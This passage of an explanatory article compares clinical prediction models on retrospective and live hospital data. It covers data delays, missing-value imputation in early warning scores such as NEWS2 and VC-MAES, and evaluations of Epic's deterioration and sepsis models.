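| Ward locations | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

The largest gain came from past medications. Records of these can be incomplete because, when a patient returns three days after leaving hospital, the earlier stay may not have reached the warehouse yet. The team filled such gaps from the live tables, but the two sources did not always match. The inputs also covered only earlier stays classed as inpatient, and staff can change that classification later.

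Ötles and colleagues trace the differences to two causes that need different remedies. One cause was the live route. For instance, both routes received the same ward locations from the record system but converted them into codes differently. Developers can fix this by using the same conversion software for both.

Other differences arose because staff and software keep revising the record. Doctors change the start and end dates of medications, a first laboratory result can lead to further tests under a new name, and the flag that marks a result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. A faster connection would not help, because the final version does not exist when the model runs. The team therefore replaced medication orders with records of doses actually given. Orders appear earlier, but doctors often cancel or alter them, whereas a record of a dose given rarely changes and so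 would look the same live as in the warehouse.

### How strong the evidence is

The AUROC intervals overlap heavily. The 95% interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the live model may have ranked patients somewhat better than in the retrospective test, or much worse. The intervals are wide because infections were rare, with 157 in the earlier year and 188 in the later one. Ötles and colleagues acknowledge that the infrastructure effect on AUROC was not statistically significant.

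Overlapping confidence intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially between the two datasets for 2020–21, which contain the same patients. Scores from the live and warehouse data had a correlation of 0.9, so much of the random variation would cancel out in a patient-by-patient comparison. The team instead resampled each dataset separately, which probably made the infrastructure effect look more uncertain than it was. The study shows that the live inputs differed from the warehouse inputs, but it gives only weak evidence that this worsened the model's ranking of patients.

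The Brier scores have narrow intervals and clearly rose between years, but both are poor. Only 0.7% of patients became infected, so giving every patient a risk of 0.7% would produce a Brier score of about 0.007. Infected patients could have added at most 0.007 to the average, even if the model had given them all a risk of zero. Nearly all of the 0.189 must therefore come from high scores for patients who stayed well, partly because the team used each patient's highest daily score. The scores can't be read as actual probabilities of infection, although Ötles and colleagues call the calibration "fair".

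### What the small average gap concealed

Although AUROC fell by only 0.011, the scores would have been much less useful to a hospital acting on them. The team set an alert threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from 2018–19. Of the patients who scored above it, 3.6% (about one in 28) became infected in the 2019–20 test, compared with 2.6% (about one in 38) in the live year. Because the threshold was fixed, the general rise in scores probably explains part of this drop.

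The live route also failed to run on 10 of the 356 days, and no patient received a score on those days. Between mid-December and February, a problem with the feed of admissions, discharges and transfers delayed some of the data. For 46 stays (0.2%), the highest live score differed from the highest warehouse score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 41 of these stays, the live route had failed on many days, usually more than seven. These stays were too few to change the average over all 26,864 stays much.

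Comparing the highest score from each stay can also hide delays. If a patient's risk score should have risen on Tuesday but the live score rose only on Friday, the highest score may be the same for both data routes, even though staff had three fewer days to act on the score and try to prevent the infection.

### Results still pending when the model runs

The Michigan comparison combined late data with miscoded and revised data. *MILM* (2026), by Chung, Li and colleagues, examines late data separately. It uses MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital, which records both when staff collected a sample and when its result became available. The models tested make a prediction 24 hours after a patient enters intensive care. At that point, about 3.3% of the first day's laboratory values (2.7 of about 82 per patient) were still pending. For notes, 13.5% were pending in one group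 of patients and 14% in another, largely overlapping group.

Pending values were mostly from the end of the 24 hours, when measurements best reflect the patient's current state. Creatinine results took a median of 65 minutes to arrive, so results for more than half of the samples drawn in the last hour would still have been pending. Notes took a median of over three hours. Most patients had few or no pending values, but some were missing 10% to 30% of their data.

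These figures describe closely monitored patients. Chung and colleagues included only stays with at least 64 laboratory measurements and two to six notes (all radiology reports) on the first day. When the database did not record an arrival time, they assumed the result had arrived on time, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

They then tested how much the pending values mattered for predicting death in hospital. For their own models, they adapted Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read a patient's results as a list of times, tests and values. They trained one version only on complete records. They trained the other first on records with the values removed, so that it had to learn from which tests staff ordered and when, and then on complete records. They compared these versions with other models, including ISTS-PLM, which in its basic form uses only laboratory values, and FuseMoE,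 which combines laboratory values and notes.

| AUROC for death in hospital | Complete data | Pending tests left out | Pending tests listed without values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage language model | 0.813 | 0.795 | 0.803 |
| Directly trained language model | 0.808 | 0.790 | 0.792 |
| ISTS-PLM | 0.805 | 0.800 | – |
| FuseMoE | 0.762 | 0.755 | – |

The language models' scores fell by about 0.018 when the researchers left out pending tests, while ISTS-PLM's fell by only 0.005, which moved it narrowly into first place. ISTS-PLM did not use notes, which were the inputs most often late. The new ranking is uncertain because the gap between the top models is no larger than the variation between training runs. Still, a hospital that chose a model using complete data could not assume it had chosen the best one for live use.

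Listing pending tests without their values recovered almost half of the performance the two-stage model had lost. This makes sense if ordering a test is a sign that a doctor was worried. But the same approach slightly worsened predictions of which patients would have a short stay and survive, from 0.776 to 0.771. The models had not trained on records that mixed complete and pending results, and doing so might make the benefit more consistent.

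### Twelve silent trials at Stanford

The Michigan study covers one model at one hospital. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that Stanford built to run researchers' models on live records, and reports silent trials of 12 models used to test it. When a clinician signs an order for a laboratory test, such as sodium or haemoglobin, the model for that test predicts whether the result will be abnormal. The eventual aim is to discourage tests whose results are predictable.

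The team trained and tested the models on warehouse data from 2015 to 2021, then ran them live for five weeks in early 2023. All 12 models had a lower AUROC live than in testing. The drop ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium and averaged nearly 0.05. For six models, the 95% intervals of the two tests do not overlap, so this is stronger evidence of a real drop than Michigan's.

The study is weaker evidence about the cause. Corbin and colleagues suggest three explanations: patients and care had changed, some data in the warehouse were not available live, and some inputs did not match between the two sources. Unlike the Michigan team, they did not re-extract the live period's data from the warehouse to separate these explanations. The patients had certainly changed in some respects, since those with magnesium orders were on average nine years older in the live trial than in the warehouse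 data.

Corbin and colleagues report how many inputs were missing, but not which ones. The number of available inputs differed between the warehouse and live data, and the models performed better when more inputs were available. The team did not change the models in response. They recommend that hospitals use a model's silent trial to make the final decision about whether to use it, and suggest that developers consider withholding a prediction when too many inputs are missing.

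### A sequencing model that held up

Another Stanford model's AUROC did not drop on live data. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, used the same software to predict whether a genetic test for blood cancers would find a disease-causing mutation. The test covers more than 200 genes and is expensive, so reliably predicting a negative result could spare some patients the test. The model's AUROC was 0.76 on warehouse data and 0.77 on live data.

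The distributions of the model's inputs differed between the warehouse and the live record despite careful matching, and during the trial an update to the record system changed the names of medications. Like the new amiodarone code in Boston, the new names could have cut off an important input. One of the model's strongest inputs was a prescription for allopurinol, a drug doctors often give to patients with leukaemia or lymphoma.

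One likely reason for the stable result is that the developers had planned for live use. They matched the warehouse inputs to data that the live connection could supply, and they used only structured data such as diagnoses, medications and laboratory results. The model could not use free-text notes or records from other hospitals, some of which contained earlier mutation results. This limited its accuracy but did not create a new difference between test and live use, because the developers had also trained it without them.

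The trial was also small. Kim and colleagues planned for 100 live cases, and the 95% interval for the live AUROC runs from 0.66 to 0.87. The largest fall among the 12 earlier models, 0.08, would have left the AUROC at 0.68, which is within that interval. The result is consistent with a robust model, but also with a loss as large as any in the earlier trials.

### Inputs that staff complete later

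In other deployments, developers could identify which inputs were missing. *Operationalizing a real-time scoring model to predict fall risk among older adults* (Engstrom, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a model adapted for an emergency department in Wisconsin. The model predicts which older patients will fall in the six months after a visit. The research version used diagnosis codes for the visit. Professional coders added most of these codes after the visit, often several days later, but the team had thought physicians entered them during it.

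The team replaced the codes with the chief complaint, the main reason for the patient's visit, which staff record on arrival. They also cut the inputs from about 725 to 15, partly to make the model easier to maintain. They moved the alert to discharge, later than they wanted, because all the necessary information was in the record by then. AUROC fell from 0.78 for the best research model to 0.69 for the version they chose to deploy. The late codes caused only part of the drop, because the hospital also wanted a simpler type of model, which had reached only 0.72 on the research data.

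In a London study, late inputs changed which model looked best. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that estimated how many patients would need intensive care after planned surgery at three hospital sites. The smaller model had 31 inputs, mainly routine measurements and details of the operation. The larger model had 38 inputs and also used booking forms and the preassessment, a check of the patient's fitness for surgery. The forms and preassessments were 85% to 95% complete in the stored data, but only 45% to 55% complete in a three-week silent trial in 2024.

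The team added up the individual risks to forecast daily bed demand. They compared these forecasts with the hospital's existing method, which counts the intensive care beds that clinicians have requested in the record. The table gives the root mean square error in beds one day before surgery, where lower is better.

| Site and test | Smaller model | Larger model | Bed requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
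| A, stored data | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| A, live | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| B, stored data | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| B, live | 1.46 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| C, stored data | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| C, live | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.16 |

On stored data, the bed requests had the lowest error at every site, and the larger model matched or beat the smaller one. A team that saw only these results might have abandoned the project. On live data, the smaller model beat the larger one at every site and beat the bed requests at sites A and C. Both the larger model and the existing method depended on forms that staff had often not completed a day before surgery. The smaller model relied more on laboratory results and surgical details, which were 90% to 95% complete in both tests.

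The live trial included only 81 intensive care admissions, too few for the team to calculate confidence intervals for these errors. Intensive care admissions were also less common, at 11.4% of operations compared with 16.5% in the stored test data. Hunter and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to incomplete data rather than changes over time, because both models had been stable across eight months of stored data. They could check this by extracting the data from the same three weeks again, now that staff have had time to complete the forms. In future use, they plan to show how complete the data are alongside each prediction.

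## Ward early warning scores that fill gaps with old or normal values

Ward early warning scores often fill gaps in the data and display a single number, whereas the London team plans to show the gaps. The scores combine a patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and other measurements. Staff use them to find patients who are getting worse before they need intensive care or their heart stops.

The standard score in British hospitals is NEWS2. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) bases it on six measurements: respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Each scores 0 in its normal range and up to 3 points outside it, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets another 2. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review, and 7 or more for an emergency one. The College instructs staff to measure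 all six every time, but a program that calculates the score from an electronic record needs a rule for when one is missing.

### One patient, three scores

Suppose a patient is alert and breathing room air, but feverish and short of breath. The table shows three scores for this patient. The first uses complete data. For the second, the respiratory rate is missing and the software assumes a normal one. For the third, the respiratory rate and oxygen saturation are both missing, and the software reuses the values from six hours earlier, 18 breaths a minute and 96%.

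| Measurement | Current value | Points, complete data | Points, normal rate assumed | Points, old values reused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respiratory rate (per minute) | 26 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 93% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pulse (per minute) | 112 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | 0 | 0 |
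| Air or oxygen | Air | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **9** | **6** | **4** |

The patient needs an emergency review, but the score with the assumed respiratory rate triggers only an urgent one. With the old values, the ward nurse decides whether to call a doctor. Both substitutions also remove the 3 points for breathing, and a 3 on any single measurement should prompt an urgent review whatever the total.

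A falsely low score can also prolong the gap that caused it. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017), a patient who scores 5 or more needs new measurements at least every hour, but one who scores 1 to 4 needs them only every four to six hours. By the next round of measurements, the reused values could be 12 hours old.

The Royal College of Physicians cites figures for 2,003 emergency department patients with sepsis. Of those whose first score was 9 or more, 27.6% died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those who scored 5 or 6 and 5.5% of those who scored below 5. The patient in the example belongs in the highest-scoring group, but the reused values would put them in the lowest.

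Replacing a missing measurement with a normal value adds 0 to a NEWS2 score, so the total is always the lowest that the known measurements allow. Reusing the last value can make the score too high or too low. For example, if this patient had been breathing 26 times a minute six hours ago and had since recovered, the old value would keep the score too high.

The software could instead show the range of possible scores. In the second case, the known measurements add up to 6 and the respiratory rate can add 0 to 3, so the true score is between 6 and 9. A nurse who saw that range would know that counting the patient's breaths might reveal an emergency. The software could also withhold the score until someone had counted them.

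### What each method assumes

Reusing a patient's most recent measurement, known as carrying the last value forward, assumes that the patient has not changed since. This assumption is often reasonable over a few hours for a stable patient, but it is wrong for the deteriorating patients the score is meant to detect.

Normal-value imputation assumes that staff saw no reason to take the measurement. That is reasonable for blood tests that doctors order only when they are worried, but it is a poor assumption for respiratory rate. Nurses are supposed to count it for every patient, so a blank is more likely to come from a busy shift or a lost message.

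Multiple imputation uses the patient's other data to estimate the missing value. The usual version, multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), works as follows:

1. Put a rough guess in every gap.
2. Take one variable, fit a regression that predicts it from all the others, and replace its guesses with random draws from the prediction.
3. Do the same for each of the other variables, and go round several times.
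4. Repeat the whole process to make several completed datasets, run the analysis on each, and combine the results.

For the patient in the example, a fast pulse and a fever would suggest fast breathing, since, according to the College, one vital sign seldom becomes badly abnormal while the rest stay normal. Suppose that five draws for the respiratory rate are 22, 25, 19, 27 and 24. The NEWS2 totals would then be 8, 9, 6, 9 and 8. Their average is 8, which is much closer to the true score of 9 than the 6 obtained by assuming a normal rate.

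Multiple imputation has an assumption of its own. Let $X_{\text{obs}}$ be the values in the record, $X_{\text{mis}}$ the values that are missing, and $R$ the pattern of which are present and which are not. The standard method requires that

$$P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}}, X_{\text{mis}}) = P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}}).$$

The chance that a value is missing must not depend on the value itself, once the recorded data are taken into account. Statisticians call such data missing at random, which is a confusing name because the gaps can follow a strong pattern as long as the recorded data explain it. For example, the condition can still hold if nurses count breaths less often in younger patients and age is recorded.

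If a laboratory drops a tube of blood, the result is missing completely at random because the loss is unrelated to any patient's condition. But if a doctor skips a test because the patient looks well, and the record doesn't capture this, the gap depends on what the result would have been. Such data are missing not at random, and a standard MICE model will tend to fill the gap with a value typical of patients doctors chose to test.

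### The VC-MAES study

*Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of filling gaps in the patient data used by VC-MAES, a commercial score. VC-MAES uses a neural network to predict whether a ward patient will die, have a cardiac arrest or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next six hours. Several of the researchers work for AITRICS, which makes the score.

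VC-MAES requires the patient's age and five vital signs. It can also use oxygen saturation, level of consciousness and 11 blood test results. If one of these is missing, the software uses the last recorded value, or assumes a normal value if there is no earlier one. The researchers ran it as a silent trial on six wards of a hospital in Daegu, South Korea. They analysed 6,039 patient encounters, of which 217 (3.6%) ended in one of the three events.

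| Data given to VC-MAES | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| All recorded data, gaps filled by the usual method | 0.918 |
| Age and vital signs only, everything else assumed normal | 0.896 |
| All recorded data, gaps filled with values near the average | 0.883 |
| All recorded data, gaps filled by MICE | 0.827 |

The third figure is 0.885 in the paper's abstract. Even the data behind the top row were far from complete. About 80% of patients had no result for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Consciousness data were missing for every patient because the hospital assessed consciousness only in intensive care, so the researchers treated them all as fully alert.

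The two elaborate methods did worse than using no blood results. Sim and colleagues attribute this to informative missingness. Lactate results were missing for 83% of patients who had no event and 7% of patients who had an event. Of the patients with a lactate result, 17% had an event, compared with 0.3% of those without. Assuming a normal lactate for patients without a result keeps their scores low, which is usually right.

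The other methods give misleading values for tests such as C-reactive protein, which rises with infection and inflammation. About 41% of the patients without an event had no result. The rest averaged 2.8 milligrams per decilitre, over three times the upper limit of normal, presumably because doctors order the test when they suspect an infection. Filling the gaps with values near that average makes untested patients look as if they have an infection, even when their doctors didn't suspect one.

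Filling gaps with averages raised the mean score of patients without an event from 7.7 to 10.6 out of 100, but hardly changed the mean score of patients with an event. With the threshold set to catch 80% of events, false alarms rose from 14.5% to 21.7% of cases without an event. MICE would have caused much the same error, since it also estimates missing results from patients who had the test.

### How far the result reaches

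The ranking of the methods may not apply to other scores. The developers presumably trained VC-MAES on data filled in the usual way, so the network learned what a run of exactly normal values implies. The researchers then changed the filling method without retraining the network. A model trained on MICE-filled data might have performed better with that method. The study is good evidence against changing the imputation method without retraining the model, but weaker evidence that normal values are the best choice when building a new one.

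The average-based method also had an unfair advantage, yet it still lost accuracy. The researchers drew its values separately for patients who later had an event and those who did not, which can't be done in live use because no one yet knows which patients will deteriorate.

Sim and colleagues trained two more models to test whether the pattern of testing carries information by itself. The first used age and vital signs and had an AUROC of 0.831. The second also used a yes-or-no input for whether staff had ordered blood tests, without any results, and had an AUROC of 0.849. This gain of 0.018 is similar to the 0.022 gain from adding actual blood results and oxygen saturation to VC-MAES, although that is a different model.

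Some of this information may reflect the patient's ward more than the doctor's judgment. About 64% of the encounters were in obstetrics and gynaecology, but only 10 of the 217 events occurred there. The event rate was 0.3% in that department and 9.5% in internal medicine. A missing lactate result may often have just indicated that the patient was an obstetric patient. The effect could be much weaker in a hospital that has a different mix of wards or tests everybody's lactate on admission.

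The confidence intervals also look too narrow. For the AUROC of 0.918, the paper gives an interval of 0.912 to 0.924. With 217 events, an interval that counted each encounter once would normally be about four times as wide. The researchers probably treated the many scores from each patient as independent. The large drop with MICE would still be clear with a wider interval, but the smaller differences are less certain.

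### Gaps that never ended

None of these comparisons measured how long a score stays wrong after missing data return, because no measurement disappeared and came back. The researchers either deleted results for the whole stay or filled in tests that nobody had ordered. The study also included only patients with complete basic vital signs, which excludes cases like the missing respiratory rate in the NEWS2 example.

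A model like VC-MAES could have difficulty recovering from a late result because it takes a patient's history as a series of hourly values. Suppose a nurse takes blood for a lactate test at 06:00, and a stuck interface delays the high result until 11:00. By then, the series has five hourly entries with an old or normal lactate. If the software corrects those entries, the series shows high lactate since 06:00. If it only adds the new value, the series shows a sudden rise at 11:00, and the false entries can continue to affect later scores. Sim and colleagues do not report whether the software corrects earlier entries.

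During such a fault, filling gaps with normal values also treats a delayed test the same way as a test nobody ordered. A flag for tests ordered but not yet reported would distinguish the two. Listing pending tests without their values similarly helped the language model that Chung and colleagues tested.

Other research provides little evidence on this point. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* (Niakan Kalhori, Haghi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of electronic warning systems in real use and found that the studies reported system failures poorly.

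### Models that barely react to dangerous values

Restoring the right value corrects the score only if the model responds to it. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, using models that predict death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. They trained several common types of model on two public American databases. With guidance from doctors, they built test cases with dangerously abnormal or worsening vital signs, which are rare in real records.

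The models missed 66% of the injuries in these cases. According to TechTarget, they raised no alert for very slow breathing or low blood sugar, and they overestimated the risk from moderate injuries and underestimated it for severe ones. NEWS2 can't fail in this way when the measurement is present, because the doctors who designed the chart assigned a fixed score of 3 to any respiratory rate of 8 or less.

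Pias and colleagues point to the training data, in which only about one patient in eight died, so a model can do well on average while learning little about extreme cases. Imputation may add to the problem. For the neural networks, the team filled gaps with the last value from the 48 hours or, if there was none, a normal value. This leaves fewer sharp changes to learn from than the patient's real course, although the networks also received a marker showing which values were filled in. The team did not test this explanation, and the study's cases were artificial and concerned intensive care rather than wards. Still, the study gives hospitals a reason to check that a score rises when dangerous measurements arrive.

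### A new score every 15 minutes from older measurements

The Epic Deterioration Index is built into the record system that many American hospitals use, and The Hospitalist describes it as the most frequently used automated warning system of its kind. This regression model combines vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 minutes.

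The index produces a score every 15 minutes, but nurses measure vital signs less often. If they measure them every six hours in a stable patient, the index produces about two dozen scores from each set of measurements. With one blood test a day, up to 96 consecutive scores can depend on the same result.

Late charting makes the data behind a score even older. For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 nurses, doctors and physician assistants at two Massachusetts hospitals about a different warning score. Many described times when its data would be missing, such as emergencies, rapid deterioration, the arrival of new patients and heavy workloads. One nurse said "our documentation isn't always like right up to date" with events. Another wrote a single note at the end of each shift, whether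 or not anything had happened.

A value can be missing from a ward chart for opposite reasons. A missing lactate result usually means that nobody was worried. A missing respiratory rate may mean that the patient is between routine checks, or the nurse is dealing with an emergency at the bedside and will chart it later. Any fixed rule for filling the gap will be wrong in one of these situations.

The score in those interviews, called CONCERN, counts how often nurses record vital signs, comments and notes, because nurses tend to check and write about patients more often when they are worried. But some of the nurses said they had changed, or would change, what they wrote to make the score match their own view of the patient. Such changes make charting a less reliable sign of worry.

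In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) looked for information that had not yet reached the chart by training a model on the pager messages that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center sent each other about patients. They compared this model with the Epic index. At one randomly chosen moment in each stay, the index was at its alert level of 60 or more for only 17% of the patients who deteriorated within the next 12 hours. Combining the index with the messages raised the share flagged to 25%, with about the same rate of false alarms.

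AUROC for the same 12 hours rose from 0.773 to 0.797, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the combined model gave a score only when a new message had arrived. For 28% of deteriorations, nobody had sent a message in the previous 12 hours. The researchers partly blame delayed and inconsistent charting for the weakness of existing scores. That is plausible, but they did not measure the delays or test how the index would perform without them.

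### Fewer deaths after an alert programme

Scores with all these weaknesses may still help patients. In July 2026, RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers published a study in the journal *NEJM AI* of the Epic index at 11 hospitals. The hospitals had begun automatically messaging the phones of their rapid response teams, which treat deteriorating ward patients, whenever a patient's score passed 60.

In *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, Pennic (2026) summarised the results for 23,132 patients with scores that high. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% afterwards. The share assessed by a rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, without a surge in transfers to intensive care. So a score based partly on old measurements can still be accurate often enough to direct teams to the right patients.

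It is less clear how much of the drop came from the alerts, because the study compared two periods and anything else that changed between them could also have affected deaths. The odds of dying were 24% lower in the raw figures and 18% lower after adjustment for differences in patients' risk, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill to begin with. The adjustment could account only for differences that the hospitals recorded.

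RWJBarnabas Health credits the result to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages to the teams. *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patient Deterioration*, a press release published by Choose New Jersey, adds that the hospitals had spent several years preparing for the programme. Better training alone could have saved some of these patients.

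Randomised trials avoid much of this problem by comparing wards with and without a score over the same period. One trial, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, tested a score built on nursing documentation across 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. Mortality was 0.55% in the units that used the score and 0.95% in the others. This is better evidence that a warning score can save lives, although the trial tested a different score from Epic's.

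For data gaps, the main weakness of the RWJBarnabas study is that its results cover only patients whose score passed 60. If a missing or outdated value kept a deteriorating patient's score at 55, no message went out and the patient was not in the group, so a death would not appear in either percentage. Changes in charting could also have produced some of the improvement. If nurses began to record vital signs more promptly, more patients with milder illness might have passed 60, and mortality in the group would have fallen without anyone receiving better care.

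## The Epic sepsis alert before clinical suspicion and during the pandemic

The original Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted, relied partly on what doctors do once they suspect an infection, such as prescribing antibiotics. Until a doctor suspects one, prompt charting and working interfaces can't supply those inputs, just as they can't supply the result of a test nobody has ordered.

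Epic's model estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic built it from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It is a penalised logistic regression, which limits the weight of each input to reduce the influence of chance patterns in the data. The inputs cover demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, as studies differ on the interval. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

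### How a doctor's suspicion raises the score

Here is an invented patient at a hospital with the same threshold:

| Time | Event | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 08:00 | A nurse records a mild fever and a fast pulse | 4 |
| 10:00 | A doctor suspects infection, orders a blood culture and a lactate test, and prescribes antibiotics | 4 |
| 10:15 | The model recalculates with the prescription as an input | 8 |
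| 11:00 | The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis | 9 |

The alert came 15 minutes after the doctor had acted, but an evaluation that uses the formal criteria would count it as a correct alert 45 minutes before sepsis.

The rise in the score is statistically valid, because patients on new antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, but the doctor already has this evidence. When nobody has noticed a patient's sepsis, the lack of a prescription keeps the score down, even though the alert would be most useful for that patient. This is another example of informative missingness.

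### Accuracy at each stage of care

The 2021 validation covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Wong and colleagues counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a relevant diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). Using only scores from before onset, they calculated an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

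At the threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an accompanying editorial by Habib, Lin and Grant (2021), reports a positive predictive value of 12%, so about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

Doctors still gave antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed, either before sepsis onset or within three hours after it, Healthcare Innovation reported. The remaining missed patients, roughly 680, did not get antibiotics in that window. The model flagged another 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so it caught only about one in five of the patients whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

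Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the timing directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Their definition combined the CDC criteria with the federal Medicare programme's, which set the same test of inflammation and organ dysfunction. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as a sign that a clinician might already suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

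| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before sepsis criteria and any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it is little evidence of how well the model predicts sepsis. In the bottom row, the model ranks patients no better than chance. Blood culture orders made the most difference. AUROC was 0.53 using only scores from before a culture order, compared with 0.61 using only scores from before an order for fluids. This is consistent with doctors ordering cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

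Some of the drop occurs simply because the model has less data early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders by the first of the four orders and 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without any current orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. By this rough estimate, most of the loss came from earlier and sparser data, and the other 0.06 came from relying on what doctors do.

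The method may also have slightly understated both models' performance because it used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with neither sepsis nor any of the four orders could have several days of scores, while patients with sepsis often had only a few hours' worth. Having more scores raises the chance of a high one, which could explain why an AUROC was below 0.5.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% within six hours and a median lead time of 0 minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. One explanation is that some hospitals treat sicker patients.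 In a nine-hospital study described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients.

### Epic's replies

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 validation, saying the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed more patients with sepsis. It already missed two-thirds of them at a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range. Changing the threshold also would not have changed the AUROC.

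Epic has a better argument in how it defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the validation's senior author, accepted that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when the clinician intervened. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will treat sepsis, and may do so well. Singh objected that this is not the definition that matters to patients.

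Even so, the definition doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. If the intervention was usually antibiotics or fluids, the closest figure from Kamran and colleagues is the AUROC of 0.55 for scores from before either was ordered. That is still far below Epic's range, although the two analyses also identified different patients as having sepsis.

When the second Michigan study appeared in 2024, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published studies of the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had reported benefits for patients. This is a fair point about the limits of AUROC, because an alert that arrives after a doctor has ordered a culture could still get antibiotics to the patient sooner, for instance by reaching a pharmacist or a second nurse. Whether it does depends on the hospital, and Kamran and colleagues cite another study that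 found no improvement in time to antibiotics. Benefits of this kind would support using the model to speed up care that has already begun, but would not show that it finds sepsis before doctors do.

### When an input is fit for use

Developers commonly check a model for leakage, the use of information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. An antibiotic order passes this check because it is in the record when the model runs. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), Yang, Jiao and colleagues argue that an input must also exist at the stage of care for which the hospital wants the prediction. An order prompted by suspicion of sepsis is suitable for ranking patients already under investigation, but not for finding patients nobody yet suspects of having it.

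Timestamps alone can't show whether a value came from routine testing or from a doctor's suspicion. One hospital may test lactate in everyone who arrives with a fever, while another leaves the decision to the doctor, so a lactate result reflects suspicion only at the second. Yang and colleagues therefore want developers to record why each important value was obtained as well as when it became visible. They suggest choosing an observable sign of suspicion, such as the first culture order, and testing the model only on scores from before it. They also suggest repeating the test with other signs to see whether the choice affects the result.

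Deleting orders from the inputs would not fully solve the problem, because a worried nurse also measures a patient's pulse more often. Clinical judgment can also affect the outcome if the definition of sepsis depends on whether a doctor gave antibiotics. An earlier cut-off also changes which patients and scores the test includes, so the fall in accuracy before suspicion does not measure how much a model relies on doctors. The rough split of the 0.15 above has the same limitation.

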